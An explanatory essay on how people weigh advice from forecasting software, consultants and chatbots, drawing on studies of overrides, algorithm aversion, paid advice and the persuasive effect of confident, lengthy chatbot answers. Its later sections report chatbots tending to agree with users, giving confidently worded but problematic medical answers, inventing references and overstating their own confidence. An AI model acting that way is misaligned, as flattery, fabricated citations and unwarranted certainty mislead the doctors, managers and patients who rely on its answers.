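With α at 0.2, an old forecast of 100 units and sales of 150 give a new forecast of 110. The formula doesn't account for a plan to halve the price next month, so planners sometimes have good reason to adjust the forecast.

Planners at three of the four companies changed most of the software's forecasts. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier version of the study, reports that they changed 63% at the medicines company, 92% at the food company and 61% at the household products company. The retailer's planners changed only 8% in one product group and 14% in another, which brings the share for all 66,068 forecasts down to 19%. Leaving about 90% of forecasts unchanged doesn't necessarily mean that the retailer's planners trusted their software more. According to *Good and Bad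 Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007), four people there had more than 26,000 forecasts to make each week, so they may not have had time to review most of them.

Whether the planners' changes helped depended heavily on whether they raised or lowered the forecast. The table shows the mean gap between forecast and actual sales, as a percentage of actual sales, before and after the changes, excluding the most extreme values.

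| Companies | Direction of change | Forecasts changed | Mean error: software | Mean error: final | Median error: software | Median error: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three manufacturers | Up | 4,013 | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Three manufacturers | Down | 3,392 | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| Retailer | Up | 3,049 | 32.1% | 64.9% | 21.2% | 43.2% |
| Retailer | Down | 2,409 | 40.9% | 28.5% | 25.0% | 20.9% |

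Downward changes helped everywhere. The manufacturers' upward changes slightly reduced the median error but raised the mean, because a minority of them overshot badly. Overall, the manufacturers' planners cut the mean error by 3.6 points. By my arithmetic from the table, making only the downward changes would have cut it by about nine.

When the manufacturers raised a forecast, they moved it in the wrong direction 34.4% of the time, compared with 28.3% when they lowered it. Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, since planners tend to share their sales colleagues' hopes for a promotion.

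The comparison that makes the retailer's upward changes look disastrous is partly unfair. Its planners were often estimating the stock needed to cover all but the most extreme demand, which is higher than the most likely sales. They called both figures forecasts, so colleagues could easily have confused the two. The software wasn't very good either, as repeating the previous week's sales would have been more accurate.

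Large changes helped more than small ones. When the manufacturers' planners made an upward change bigger than the median, they picked the right direction 74% of the time, compared with 55% for smaller ones. For downward changes, the figures were 79% and 63%. Fildes and Goodwin argue that a planner needs nerve, and usually solid information, to make a large change. Planners seemed to make many of the small ones mainly to show that they were doing their job.

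As with hospital logs, researchers can't calculate a weight of advice from these records. The software may have strongly influenced some of the final forecasts, even where the planner changed them.

### Overrides in shops

Store managers sometimes override software to account for things it leaves out. Van Donselaar and colleagues (2010), in *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, studied orders for 19,417 combinations of product and store at five supermarkets. Managers regularly moved orders from busy days to earlier, quieter ones. They took into account the cost of unpacking and shelving goods, which the software ignored. The researchers then built a method that learned from the managers' changes, and it spread the work more evenly than the managers did while holding similar amounts of stock.

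Overrides at the fashion chain Zara were harder to justify. In 2008 Zara tested software that recommended markdowns during clearance sales, and revenue from those sales rose by 5.8% in the two pilot countries. Zara then introduced the software elsewhere but let each country's manager set the final price. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) reports that during the winter 2010 sales in 56 countries, managers followed the recommended price in 61.0% of cases where Zara owned the stores and 46.4% where franchisees did. Most overrides set a lower price than recommended, often when the software had recommended no markdown.

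Before the software, managers cut prices when stock looked unlikely to sell out by the end of the sales. The software was designed to maximize revenue, which can mean leaving some stock unsold. Managers earned more when revenue was higher, so they had reason to want this too, but they kept to their old rule. In the countries where Zara owned the stores, each extra week that stock would take to sell raised the probability that a manager would override the software by 2.3%.

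Having more prices to set made managers of Zara's own stores more likely to override the software, but made franchise managers, if anything, slightly more likely to accept its prices.

Zara later added a revenue figure to the screen, which made no significant difference. When it also added a reference point for judging that figure, adherence among franchise managers rose by 9.5 percentage points. IESE's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* (2023) reports that managers who overrode the software more often earned less revenue, although managers in difficult markets may also have had more reason to override it. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca also can't tell whether a manager who accepted a price had already chosen it.

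### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Overriding a forecast tends to reduce accuracy if the forecast is usually better than the person's own judgment, as it often is. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, cite a meta-analysis of 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour, in which algorithms outperformed human forecasters by 10% on average. They studied why people still choose the human forecaster.

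Dietvorst and his co-authors ran five experiments with about 2,400 participants in total. In the first, 361 people played an admissions officer and predicted how well real business-school applicants had done. Some participants first watched a statistical model make 15 predictions and saw how each turned out. Others made 15 predictions themselves, did both, or did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10. The model was more accurate than the humans in all five experiments, but people who had seen it make predictions were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat the human. The effect persisted when the alternative was another participant's judgment. The researchers concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after the same mistake.

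A follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018), tested whether people would be more willing to use a model if they could adjust its forecasts. In one experiment, 288 people predicted 20 school students' percentile scores on a maths test, knowing that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they had to use its forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32% chose the model. When they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% did, and when they could replace any 10 of the 20 forecasts, 73% did. The people who could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles moved it by only 4.7 on average, and they forecast more accurately than the group offered only unchanged forecasts. In a later experiment, how much people could adjust the forecasts made no difference to how many chose the model.

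Another group in the same experiment saw the model's forecasts and could use them however they liked. Their answers differed from the model's by 8.2 percentiles on average, compared with 18.7 for people who did not see the model's forecasts. People who would have refused to let the model decide may therefore still have given its forecasts considerable weight.

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found the opposite of aversion: people relied more on advice when they believed it came from an algorithm. In one judge-advisor experiment, about 200 people estimated a stranger's weight from a photograph. They all saw the same advice, but some were told it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. The average weight of advice was 0.45 when participants believed the source was an algorithm and 0.30 when they believed it was people. The preference for the algorithm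 also appeared in forecasts of songs' popularity and of romantic attraction.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, whereas participants in the 2015 experiments became averse to algorithms after seeing them err. Logg and colleagues also mostly compared an algorithm with another adviser, and the preference for the algorithm weakened when participants had to choose between its estimate and their own. Professionals who regularly made forecasts gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did, which made them less accurate. The reluctance of Zara's country managers fits this pattern, since they were experienced and were comparing software with their own judgment.

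Some of the disagreement probably comes from how researchers asked the question. Someone who gives an algorithm's estimate a weight of 0.45 relies slightly more on their own, so if forced to pick one, they might well pick their own and count as averse to algorithms. Letting people blend the two would then seem to reduce aversion, even though their opinion of the algorithm hadn't changed. But this can't explain the 2015 results, because every group faced the same all-or-nothing choice.

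Whether people prefer advice from a person or a computer also depends on the task. Logg and colleagues cite studies in which people preferred their friends' recommendations of books, films and jokes to a computer's. In *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 163 studies, Xin Qin and colleagues found that people preferred AI when they considered it more capable than a human and saw no need to tailor the decision to an individual. Otherwise they tended to prefer the human.

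### What a chatbot adds

A manager who asks a chatbot about the second shop can get a recommendation with several paragraphs of reasons, which neither a spreadsheet nor a sales forecast provides. But the recommendation may depend on a growth rate that the chatbot doesn't state unless asked, and the rate it then gives might not be the one that led to the recommendation. Herndon was able to find the faulty formula because Reinhart and Rogoff sent him their spreadsheet, and a chatbot's answer usually comes with no such file.

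Chatbot users may also have less reason to become averse to the chatbot's advice. A planner sees each month how far off the software's forecast was, but a manager who asks a chatbot a one-off question may never find out whether the answer was right. The manager can also object to an answer and have the chatbot revise it. In the 2018 experiment, the chance to make small changes more than doubled the share of people willing to use an imperfect model.

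## Human consultants

Long before chatbots, a manager who wanted a recommendation with reasons could hire a consultant. Management consultants talk with their clients, take on almost any business problem, fit their recommendations to the firm and defend them in meetings. They therefore resemble chatbots more closely than drug alerts or sales forecasts do. For the same reason, they are the hardest case to reconcile with the claim that earlier decision support had little influence.

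In *What Does Consulting Do?* (2025), Bijnens, Jäger and Schoefer used Belgian tax records from 2002 to 2023 to identify the clients of the ten largest strategy consultancies. Most clients were large firms. The median client spent about €245,000 a year, and the median engagement lasted at most a year. In an earlier study, chief executives named consultants among the three groups of outsiders they spent the most working time with.

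### What gives a consultant's advice weight

People give more weight to advice when they believe the adviser is an expert, or is better educated or more experienced than they are. A client usually can't check a consultant's advice before acting on it, so the client has to rely on the consultancy's reputation. The consultancy risks that reputation if the advice fails, which gives the client some reason to trust the advice.

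Consultants also begin many engagements by diagnosing where the firm is inefficient, using its own figures and information from its staff. Yaniv and colleagues suggested that people discount advice because they can't see the reasons behind it. If so, a client who has watched the consultants collect the evidence should discount their advice less.

A consultant's fee may also lead clients to give the advice more weight. Gino (2008) tested this in three judge-advisor experiments, reported in *Do we listen to advice just because we paid for it?* Participants guessed the dates of events in American history and earned a bonus for each answer close enough to the right year. The advice on each question was another participant's guess, picked at random. Participants knew this, so they had no reason to think paid advice was better than free advice.

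In the first experiment, 73 students could get advice on one set of 15 questions for free and on another set for $4. Of these students, 95% took the free advice and 56% bought the paid advice. They gave free advice an average weight of 0.46 and paid advice 0.72. The students who bought advice gave free advice a weight of only about 0.4, so the difference doesn't seem to come only from buyers being less sure of their own answers. In the second experiment, 88 people received all the advice whether they wanted it or not, and the weights were 0.42 for free advice and 0.62 for advice they were charged for.

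The third experiment dealt most directly with the buyers' self-selection. Participants who asked for advice agreed to let a coin toss decide whether they paid for it.

| Fee if the toss went against them | Weight of advice, free | Weight of advice, paid |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.38 (21 people) | 0.51 (23 people) |
| $2 | 0.47 (13 people) | 0.65 (23 people) |

Gino attributes the extra weight people gave to paid advice to the sunk-cost effect, in which people use something because they don't want to waste the money they paid for it. Participants' ratings of the advice's accuracy had almost no relation to the weight they gave it, which counts against the idea that they took the price as a sign of quality. Because the advisers knew no more than the participants, the best weight to give the advice was about 0.5, and paying led most groups to exceed it.

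There is reason to be cautious about these results. Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in May 2025 after an investigation concluded that she had committed research misconduct in four papers on dishonesty, according to the Washington Examiner's *Harvard revokes tenure from professor for first time in eight decades*. She denies it, and told Byrne (2025), in *After Losing Tenure, Francesca Gino Maintains Her Innocence*, that Harvard had blocked her from defending herself publicly. The paid-advice paper is on a different subject, but she was its only author, so no co-author can vouch for the data. Many Co-Authors, a site that records where the data in her papers came from, has no statement from her in its entry for the paper, *Living #136*.

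Other researchers' work gives the paid-advice effect only partial support. Gino describes two earlier experiments, by Sniezek and colleagues and by Patt and colleagues, in which people used advice more after committing money to it in advance. But those advisers were experts, so participants may have been responding to the expertise. In *Ignoring Good Advice*, Ronayne and Sgroi (2018) let 1,503 people submit either their own score on a task or that of a higher-scoring adviser. About a quarter of the time, people submitted their own score and lost money as a result, and they were less likely to use an adviser who was relatively highly paid. That experiment concerned what the adviser earned, not what the participant had spent. Clients of a consultancy usually know both, so a high fee could make them more attentive or more resentful.

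### Justifying a decision already made

Bijnens and colleagues describe three common views of what consulting does. The first is that consultants spread good management practices. The second, which they trace to writers such as Pfeffer and McKenna, is that consultants lend legitimacy to decisions managers have already made, so consultants may be useful even to a manager who doesn't need advice. The third, held by critics, is that consulting helps managers or owners take a larger share of a firm's income at the expense of its workers.

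Suppose a chief executive has privately decided to close a factory, and hires a consultancy that recommends closing it. Adherence would be 100%, but the weight of advice can't be calculated, because the first estimate and the advice are identical and the formula gives 0 / 0. The consultants haven't changed the chief executive's mind, but they may have changed the outcome, if the board would have refused to close the factory without an outside report. Neither measure detects this kind of influence on the people the client has to persuade.

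There is little evidence that consultants often do this. In the Belgian data, Bijnens and colleagues compared firms that suddenly spent much more on consulting with similar firms that didn't. Over five years, value added per worker was 3.6% higher on average in the firms that hired consultants. Average wages rose by 2.7%, and workers' share of income didn't fall, which is evidence against the view that consultants mainly help owners at workers' expense. Dismissals rose slightly.

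But a report that helps a manager push through a sensible reorganisation would raise productivity whether or not the reorganisation was the consultants' idea. Tax records show what a firm paid, but not what its managers had already decided. To separate the two views, a researcher would have to ask managers for their plans before the consultants arrived. The firms also chose whether to hire consultants, so some of the gain may come from changes that were already under way.

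A chatbot seems less useful for this purpose. A board can easily ask the same chatbot and may get a different answer, and no firm has put its name to the recommendation. It can still help a manager feel more comfortable with a decision already made, or write a persuasive case for it.

### A randomised trial in Indian textile plants

A stronger test of whether consulting changes how firms are run is to assign it at random. Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013), in *Does Management Matter?*, did this with large textile firms in India. The trial covered 17 firms and ran from 2008 to 2011, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Impact of Management Consulting on Firm Productivity in India*. It worked as follows:

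1. Consultants spent a month in every plant, including those in the control group, diagnosing how it was run.
2. In the treatment plants, they then spent four more months helping managers put the recommendations into practice.
3. The researchers compared the two groups' management practices and performance.

The plants paid nothing, so a sunk-cost effect can't explain what they did with the advice.

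Plants that got only the diagnosis typically didn't adopt the more complex practices, such as daily quality meetings and clearly defined roles, according to the Innovation Growth Lab's summary of the trial. In the plants that also got help, quality defects fell by about a third and inventory by about a sixth. Output rose by 9.4%, productivity by about 17% in the first year, and annual profit by about $325,000. The consultants said the work would have cost around $250,000 at commercial rates, which a profit gain of that size would repay in about nine months. A 2010 draft of the paper put the productivity gain at about 10%, so the size of that gain is less certain than its direction.

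With so few firms, a handful of unusual plants could have moved the averages. The consultants also visited every plant in the trial, so it can't measure the effect of the diagnosis by itself. Still, plants that got four months of help changed much more than those that got only a month of diagnosis. A plant manager can get a list of sensible practices from a chatbot in a minute, but the treatment plants also had someone on the shop floor, week after week, getting the practices to work.

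### Consultants and chatbots compared

| | Consultant | General-purpose chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per question | High, and usually part of a large project fee | Close to zero once the user has free access or a subscription |
| Availability | By appointment, usually for one project | At any hour, within seconds |
| Liability | Has a contract and a reputation to lose, though contracts often cap damages | Terms of use commonly leave the user to check the answers |
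| Interests | Hourly fees and repeat business | Subscriptions and continued use |
| Memory of the client | Learns the firm during the project, and may take that knowledge away at the end | Has what the user types or uploads, and in some products details from earlier conversations |
| Willingness to disagree | Can refuse the work or contradict the client, at some risk to future fees | Will give objections if asked, but tends to agree with the user |

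The difference in cost probably has its largest effect on how often people ask for advice. If a client spending €245,000 a year got answers to 50 substantial questions, each would cost €4,900, so few managers would hire a consultancy for a minor decision such as whether to reorder printer paper. A manager can ask a chatbot about that as well as about a major decision such as closing a factory. If Gino's results hold, though, the low price also removes one reason to give the chatbot's answers much weight.

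Neither consultants nor chatbot providers have interests that exactly match their clients'. A consultant paid by the hour has a reason to find more work, and one who hopes to be rehired has a reason not to contradict the chief executive. Bijnens and colleagues surveyed 37 current and former consultants, most of them senior, who reported that turning down prospective clients was relatively rare. When it happened, the usual reasons were conflicts of interest and ethical or reputational concerns, each cited by 50%. A chatbot's provider also benefits when users are pleased, but no client's fee depends on one answer.

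Liability is harder to assess. Clients seldom get their money back when a strategy fails, so a consultancy mainly risks losing business. But a manager who follows a consultant's bad advice can share the blame with the consultant, whereas one who follows a chatbot's bad advice is likely to be asked why they trusted it. Careful managers will therefore probably rely less on a chatbot than on a consultant for decisions that others will later examine.

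### When the client also asks a chatbot

Consultants now have to account for clients who check their advice against a chatbot's. Liu and Sinchaisri, who used a city-manager game to measure how much weight people gave to different advisers, also modeled this situation mathematically. In the model, an adviser makes one recommendation without knowing whether the client will also consult a personal AI assistant, but can predict the assistant's advice. The client then averages the available opinions, giving more weight to the ones they trust more.

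Suppose a consultant thinks a firm should order 100 units, the client's own first guess is also 100, and a chatbot would say 130. The client trusts all three equally and has an even chance of asking the chatbot. If the consultant recommends 100, the client orders 100 without the chatbot and 110 with it. In the model, the consultant does better by recommending about 91. The client then orders either 95.5 or 107, and the average squared error falls from 50 to about 35. The consultant recommends a number they believe is too low to offset the chatbot's possible upward effect on the order.

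In the model, the consultant misses the target most when it is uncertain whether the client will ask the chatbot. The consultant could offset the chatbot's answer exactly if the client always asked, and would have nothing to offset if the client never did.

Liu and Sinchaisri tried a simple version of this in the last block of the game. In some rounds, they adjusted the municipal system's number to be as far from the true answer as the personal assistant's, but on the opposite side. Participants' average error was 24.9 in these rounds and 30.3 when the system's advice was unadjusted. The gain could easily be chance, since the 95% range for the difference runs from 15.4 lower to 4.5 higher, and only 37 of the 69 participants did better with the adjusted advice. Adjusting the numbers also required the true answer, which a consultant wouldn't have.

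In a further version of the model, the client believes that the chatbot knows something about the client's own circumstances that the consultant doesn't. If the client thinks that half of the uncertainty comes from things only the chatbot knows, the chatbot's weight in the example above rises from 0.33 to 0.45 and the consultant's falls from 0.33 to 0.18, even if the chatbot is no more accurate. A consultant who has spent months inside the firm would lose less weight, because the client knows that the consultant has seen its circumstances too.

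### The same kind of advice under different labels

The first block of the city-manager game left out much of what separates a consultant from a chatbot, including conversation, because the advice was only a number with a label. Players gave similar weight to advice from the personal assistant and the human expert (0.41 and 0.44, calculated round by round). The widest gap was 0.056, between the municipal system and the expert, and a gap at least that large would occur about 18% of the time if the labels made no difference.

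Labels may still have an effect. Each participant saw only two rounds with each label, and differences between the tasks could have hidden a real preference. Logg and colleagues, who did use the same advice under both labels, found that people gave it more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm. But their participants, like Liu and Sinchaisri's, couldn't question the adviser or hear its reasons. Live chats with human and chatbot advisers come closer to what a client experiences.

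In *Human aversion?*, Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025) tested how a chatbot, rather than a person, weighs predictions from people and machines. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4 two predictions at a time, along with each predictor's error in the previous round, and asked it for a final prediction. They labelled each prediction as coming from a person, a machine-learning model or an unknown source. After allowing for the previous error, a human label lowered the weight GPT-4 gave a prediction by about 1.5 points on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with an unknown source. A machine label made no significant difference.

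Feng and colleagues also conclude that GPT-4 penalised human errors more severely than machine errors, but their estimates for predictors with high error rates don't support this. For each extra unit of previous error, human predictions lost 0.063 points more than unidentified ones, and machine predictions lost 0.075 points more. The experiment suggests that a manager who asks a chatbot to weigh a consultant's forecast against a software forecast could get an answer that favours the software, though a difference of 1.5 points would rarely change the decision. It doesn't measure how people respond to labels.

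## Fluent and confident answers

In the city-manager game, participants saw each adviser's recommendation as a bare number. A chatbot usually gives its recommendation within several paragraphs of tidy prose, and many people suspect that this fluency alone makes its advice more convincing than an alert.

"Fluency" is often used loosely for several properties that can vary separately. Psychologists use the term "processing fluency" for how easily a person takes in information. Stated confidence is how sure the wording sounds, an explanation gives reasons for the answer, and length is the number of words. "Stop the ibuprofen" is easy to read and sounds certain, but it gives no reason. A page of dense pharmacology that hedges every claim is long and full of reasons, but it is hard to read and sounds unsure. Chatbot answers often combine length, reasons and a confident tone, so evidence that people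 trust them doesn't show which property caused the trust.

An alert such as "Patient allergic to penicillin" is about as easy to read as text can be. This casts doubt on part of the argument from fluency, which is that people judge easy text to be truer, and that chatbot answers therefore gain credibility that alerts cannot. Compared with a chatbot's answer, an alert mostly lacks reasons and length.

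### Ease of reading and judgments of truth

In a 1999 experiment, the psychologists Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against a white background. People judged the hard-to-read statements true at about chance level and the easy ones true more often. Repetition has a similar effect. In 1977 Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino found that people rated plausible statements as truer if they had seen them in an earlier session, and a 2010 meta-analysis led by Alice Dechêne confirmed the effect. The usual explanation is that people process a familiar statement more easily and take the ease as a sign of truth.

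These experiments support the link between ease and belief, but only in a narrow setting. The researchers varied colour contrast and repetition, not the quality of the writing. Most of the statements were trivia, so participants had little else to judge them by. A doctor reading advice about a patient also has the chart, the examination and years of training, so a slight feeling of ease should count for less. The experiments also measured what people believed, not what they did.

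*Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) extends the argument to language models. Clear writing used to take effort, so it was some evidence that the author had taken care. Language models produce it with almost no effort, but readers may still treat it as a sign of care. In the study, 81 people rated passages for truth, and the average rating was 6.28 for fluent falsehoods and 5.78 for true text, a difference that could easily be chance. The participants couldn't tell the two apart, but this doesn't prove that fluency was the reason, because readers who don't know the facts would miss errors in clumsy prose too.

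People can trust a text less when they know a machine wrote it. In experiments by Altay and Gilardi (2024), readers rated headlines as less accurate when they were labeled as AI-generated, even if the headlines were true or written by a person. Chatbot users always know that a machine wrote the answer, so its fluency may persuade them less than it otherwise would.

### How easy chatbot answers are to read

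Readers seem to find AI-written text easy to read. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants compared pairs of texts, one by a person and one by a model, and found the human text more readable only about 30% of the time. They also tended to assume that a person had written the more readable text.

Medical answers are a different matter. *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025) found that the model's articles were harder to read than the human ones. Researchers usually measure this with formulas such as the Flesch reading ease score:

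score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

On the Flesch Reading Ease scale, higher scores mean easier text, and plain English usually scores between 60 and 70. "Take the tablet with food" has five words and six syllables, and scores about 100. "Postprandial administration is recommended to minimise gastrointestinal irritation" has eight words and 28 syllables, and scores about −97.

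*Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* applied the formula to recent chatbots' answers about a wrist injury. The typical score was 53 for ChatGPT 5.5, 47 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 38 for Microsoft's Copilot. All three fall short of plain English.

The two kinds of evidence are partly compatible. The formula counts only the length of words and sentences, not headings or clear order, so any answer that has to name a ligament gets a worse score. Still, chatbot prose may not always be easier to read than what doctors and patients had before. A chatbot's advantage may instead be that a user who finds an answer hard can ask for a simpler one.

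It is also unclear whether answers that are easier to read change more minds. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), about 400 people talked with a chatbot that tried to persuade them. Neither the average Flesch readability score of the answers each participant received nor their average length predicted how far the participant moved towards the chatbot's position. This is only weak evidence against the argument from fluency, because the experiment varied the chatbot's warmth and how closely it tailored its answers to the user. Both changes also made the answers easier to read, so the effect of readability is hard to isolate.

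Few studies vary ease of reading alone. To test it, researchers would give people the same recommendation with the same reasons, length and stated confidence, in either smooth or awkward prose, and then measure how much weight they gave the advice. Most findings about "fluent" chatbots actually concern confidence, length or explanation.

### Confidence that outruns accuracy

Training can make chatbots sound confident. Developers commonly have people compare pairs of answers, then train the model to produce the kind people prefer. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), raters often prefer confident answers whether or not they are correct. Readers also take an unhedged statement as a confident one, so a chatbot can sound certain without saying that it is.

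BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* (2026) describes a *BMJ Open* study that compared chatbots' tone with their accuracy. In February 2025, the researchers asked five chatbots (Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok) 50 questions each about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. They called an answer problematic if it could plausibly lead a lay reader to an ineffective treatment or to harm.

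Raters judged 30% of the 250 answers somewhat problematic and 20% highly problematic. The chatbots gave nearly all 250 answers confidently and with few caveats, and refused to answer only twice, so a reader could learn almost nothing from the tone about whether an answer was problematic. All the answers also scored as difficult to read on the Flesch scale, at about the level of a college graduate.

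Open-ended questions produced 40 of the 50 or so highly problematic answers. Doctors and managers are more likely to ask these questions than ones with a fixed set of possible answers.

The researchers worded the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, and all five chatbots now have newer versions, so the 50% figure doesn't describe everyday use. In the study of wrist injuries, eight of 44 answers (18%) contained an inaccurate or misleading statement, and none contained potentially harmful advice. All eight came from Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and none from ChatGPT 5.5 or Perplexity.

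References also make an answer sound sure, since a neatly formatted citation suggests that someone has checked the claim. In *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*, the share of invented references ranged from 18.2% to 50.0% for ChatGPT-5.2 and from 10.0% to 58.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions, which looks less thorough but doesn't mislead readers with invented references.

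Asking the chatbot how sure it is may not help much. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), researchers had models state their confidence in each of four options, only one of which could be right, so the four figures should have added up to 100%. The totals ranged from 135% to 243% when the researchers presented the options as the user's answers, and from 198% to 315% when they presented them as the model's own.

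Chatbots aren't always more assertive than people, though. The model-written COVID-19 articles scored slightly lower for certainty than the human-written ones, so the mismatch between tone and accuracy probably varies with the model and the question.

### How users interpret confidence and length

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how much people infer from the wording of an answer. Each of the 301 participants saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Some participants saw multiple-choice questions, from school to professional level, answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2, and others saw trivia questions answered by a version of GPT-4o.

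The researchers also calculated the models' internal confidence, which is the probability a model assigns to its own answer. Users don't normally see this number. On AUC, the measure Wong and colleagues used for the sepsis model, internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78 at telling right answers from wrong ones. The participants' estimates scored about 0.59 or 0.60, little better than guessing. The models therefore had usable information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but their default explanations conveyed very little of it.

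Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. This may be partly because the researchers picked questions to cover the whole range of the models' confidence. More of the questions were hard than usual, and the models got only 50% to 55% right, so a participant who expected the usual accuracy would have overestimated the models. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why participants were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

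In a second experiment, the researchers had the models say that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and give a long explanation, a short one or none. Participants thought an answer was more likely to be right when it sounded surer and when it was longer. GPT-3.5's long explanations typically had 115 words and its short ones 34. Long explanations didn't help people spot mistakes, since the AUC was 0.54 with them and 0.57 with no explanation.

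This is good evidence that confident wording and length make people believe an answer, which is a different claim from the one about ease of reading. Alerts could also be worded confidently, but it would be harder to make them as long, because a doctor who sees dozens a day won't read 115 words on each.

The researchers also imitated a chatbot that sounds unsure when it is, by keeping only the responses whose wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. Participants' estimates became more accurate, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve, because most of them lacked the knowledge to do better. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time, and when they chose a different one, they were right in 33% of those cases, against 39% for the model. Someone who knows that an answer is doubtful still needs another way to find the right one, and a specialist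 is more likely to have it.

### Three formats of advice for radiologists

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested specialists. They recruited 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years' medical experience and gave each the same 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case had a short description and one or two scans, and the radiologists typed in a diagnosis. One group worked alone. The other three saw advice that GPT-4 had written from the same description and scans, in one of three formats:

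- a single diagnosis, with little or no explanation
- a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification
- step-by-step reasoning leading to one diagnosis

The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in. The table shows how much each format changed the radiologists' accuracy compared with the group that worked alone, in percentage points with 95% ranges, and how often their diagnosis matched GPT-4's. For the list, a match means agreement with the first diagnosis.

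| Format | Average length | GPT-4's accuracy | Gain in radiologists' accuracy | Adherence, diagnosis and explanation right | Adherence, both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 63 words | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 90.1% | 30.6% |
| Ranked list | 209 words | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 87.7% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 189 words | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 90.8% | 30.4% |

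These results fit poorly with the idea that fluent prose makes people believe whatever it says. Radiologists followed GPT-4's wrong advice equally often whether it gave step-by-step reasoning or a single diagnosis with a third as many words. The list format misled them most, though it was about as long as the reasoning and read less like a continuous argument. Radiologists rated all the formats about equally helpful, so their ratings didn't show which would mislead them most.

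Spitzer and colleagues argue that step-by-step reasoning lets a doctor check each step against their own knowledge and reject the advice when a step is wrong. A list of diagnoses offers less to check, and a list of five can seem complete. Spitzer and colleagues cite a 1978 study by Fischhoff and colleagues of fault trees, which are branching diagrams of the possible causes of a problem, such as a car failing to start. People shown a tree with missing branches greatly underestimated how much was missing.

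The results only partly support the idea that radiologists were checking the reasoning. When GPT-4 reached the right diagnosis by faulty reasoning, 94.0% of the radiologists' diagnoses still matched it, slightly more than when the reasoning was sound. Careful checking should have made some of them doubt the diagnosis. They may have recognised that it was correct and not minded the faulty reasoning. The experiment didn't record what they thought before seeing the advice, so, as with Zara's prices, a match doesn't prove that they followed it.

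The formats also differed in the quality of advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step made it more accurate. When Spitzer and colleagues used a regression to adjust for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage over the other formats. But the advantage disappeared when they kept only the cases that GPT-4 got entirely right in every format or entirely wrong in every format. Participants' accuracy in those cases was 94.0% with reasoning, 95.8% with the list, 89.6% with a single diagnosis and 77.6% without help. These figures come from only eight of the 20 cases. The analysis also excluded the cases where GPT-4's results differed between formats, which is where the format was most likely to matter.

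The figures for wrong advice are even less reliable. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 was wrong on only four cases, so the 30.4% reflects how 23 radiologists reacted to four mistakes. The list's first choice was wrong on seven cases, and some of those mistakes may simply have been more plausible. Still, doctors can follow wrong advice from a language model. In a trial Sánchez cites, even physicians trained in AI literacy did so.

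The radiologists took part in late 2025, but the advice came from an early 2024 version of GPT-4. Current models make fewer mistakes, so doctors would gain more from advice in any format but have fewer chances to practise rejecting bad advice. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a ranked list might suit a more accurate model. The step-by-step text that doctors check may also be plausible without showing how the model actually reached its diagnosis.

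### How much of an answer clinicians read

Fluent writing can only persuade people who read it, and clinicians may only skim a chatbot's answers. Rahdari and colleagues watched 12 American clinicians work through two complex cases drawn from real patient records, with a chatbot available. In 86% of encounters, clinicians used it to look up facts such as doses and contraindications. They gave it detailed information about the patient in 82% of encounters, but in 70% they only scanned the answer for a keyword, a number or a sign that their plan was acceptable. One doctor decided aloud on a course of antibiotics, asked the chatbot about the dose, read only as far as the dosing information and went back to the case.

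This weakens the argument from fluency at an earlier point than the other studies do, because a doctor who reads only the dose gets little from the surrounding paragraphs, however well written they are.

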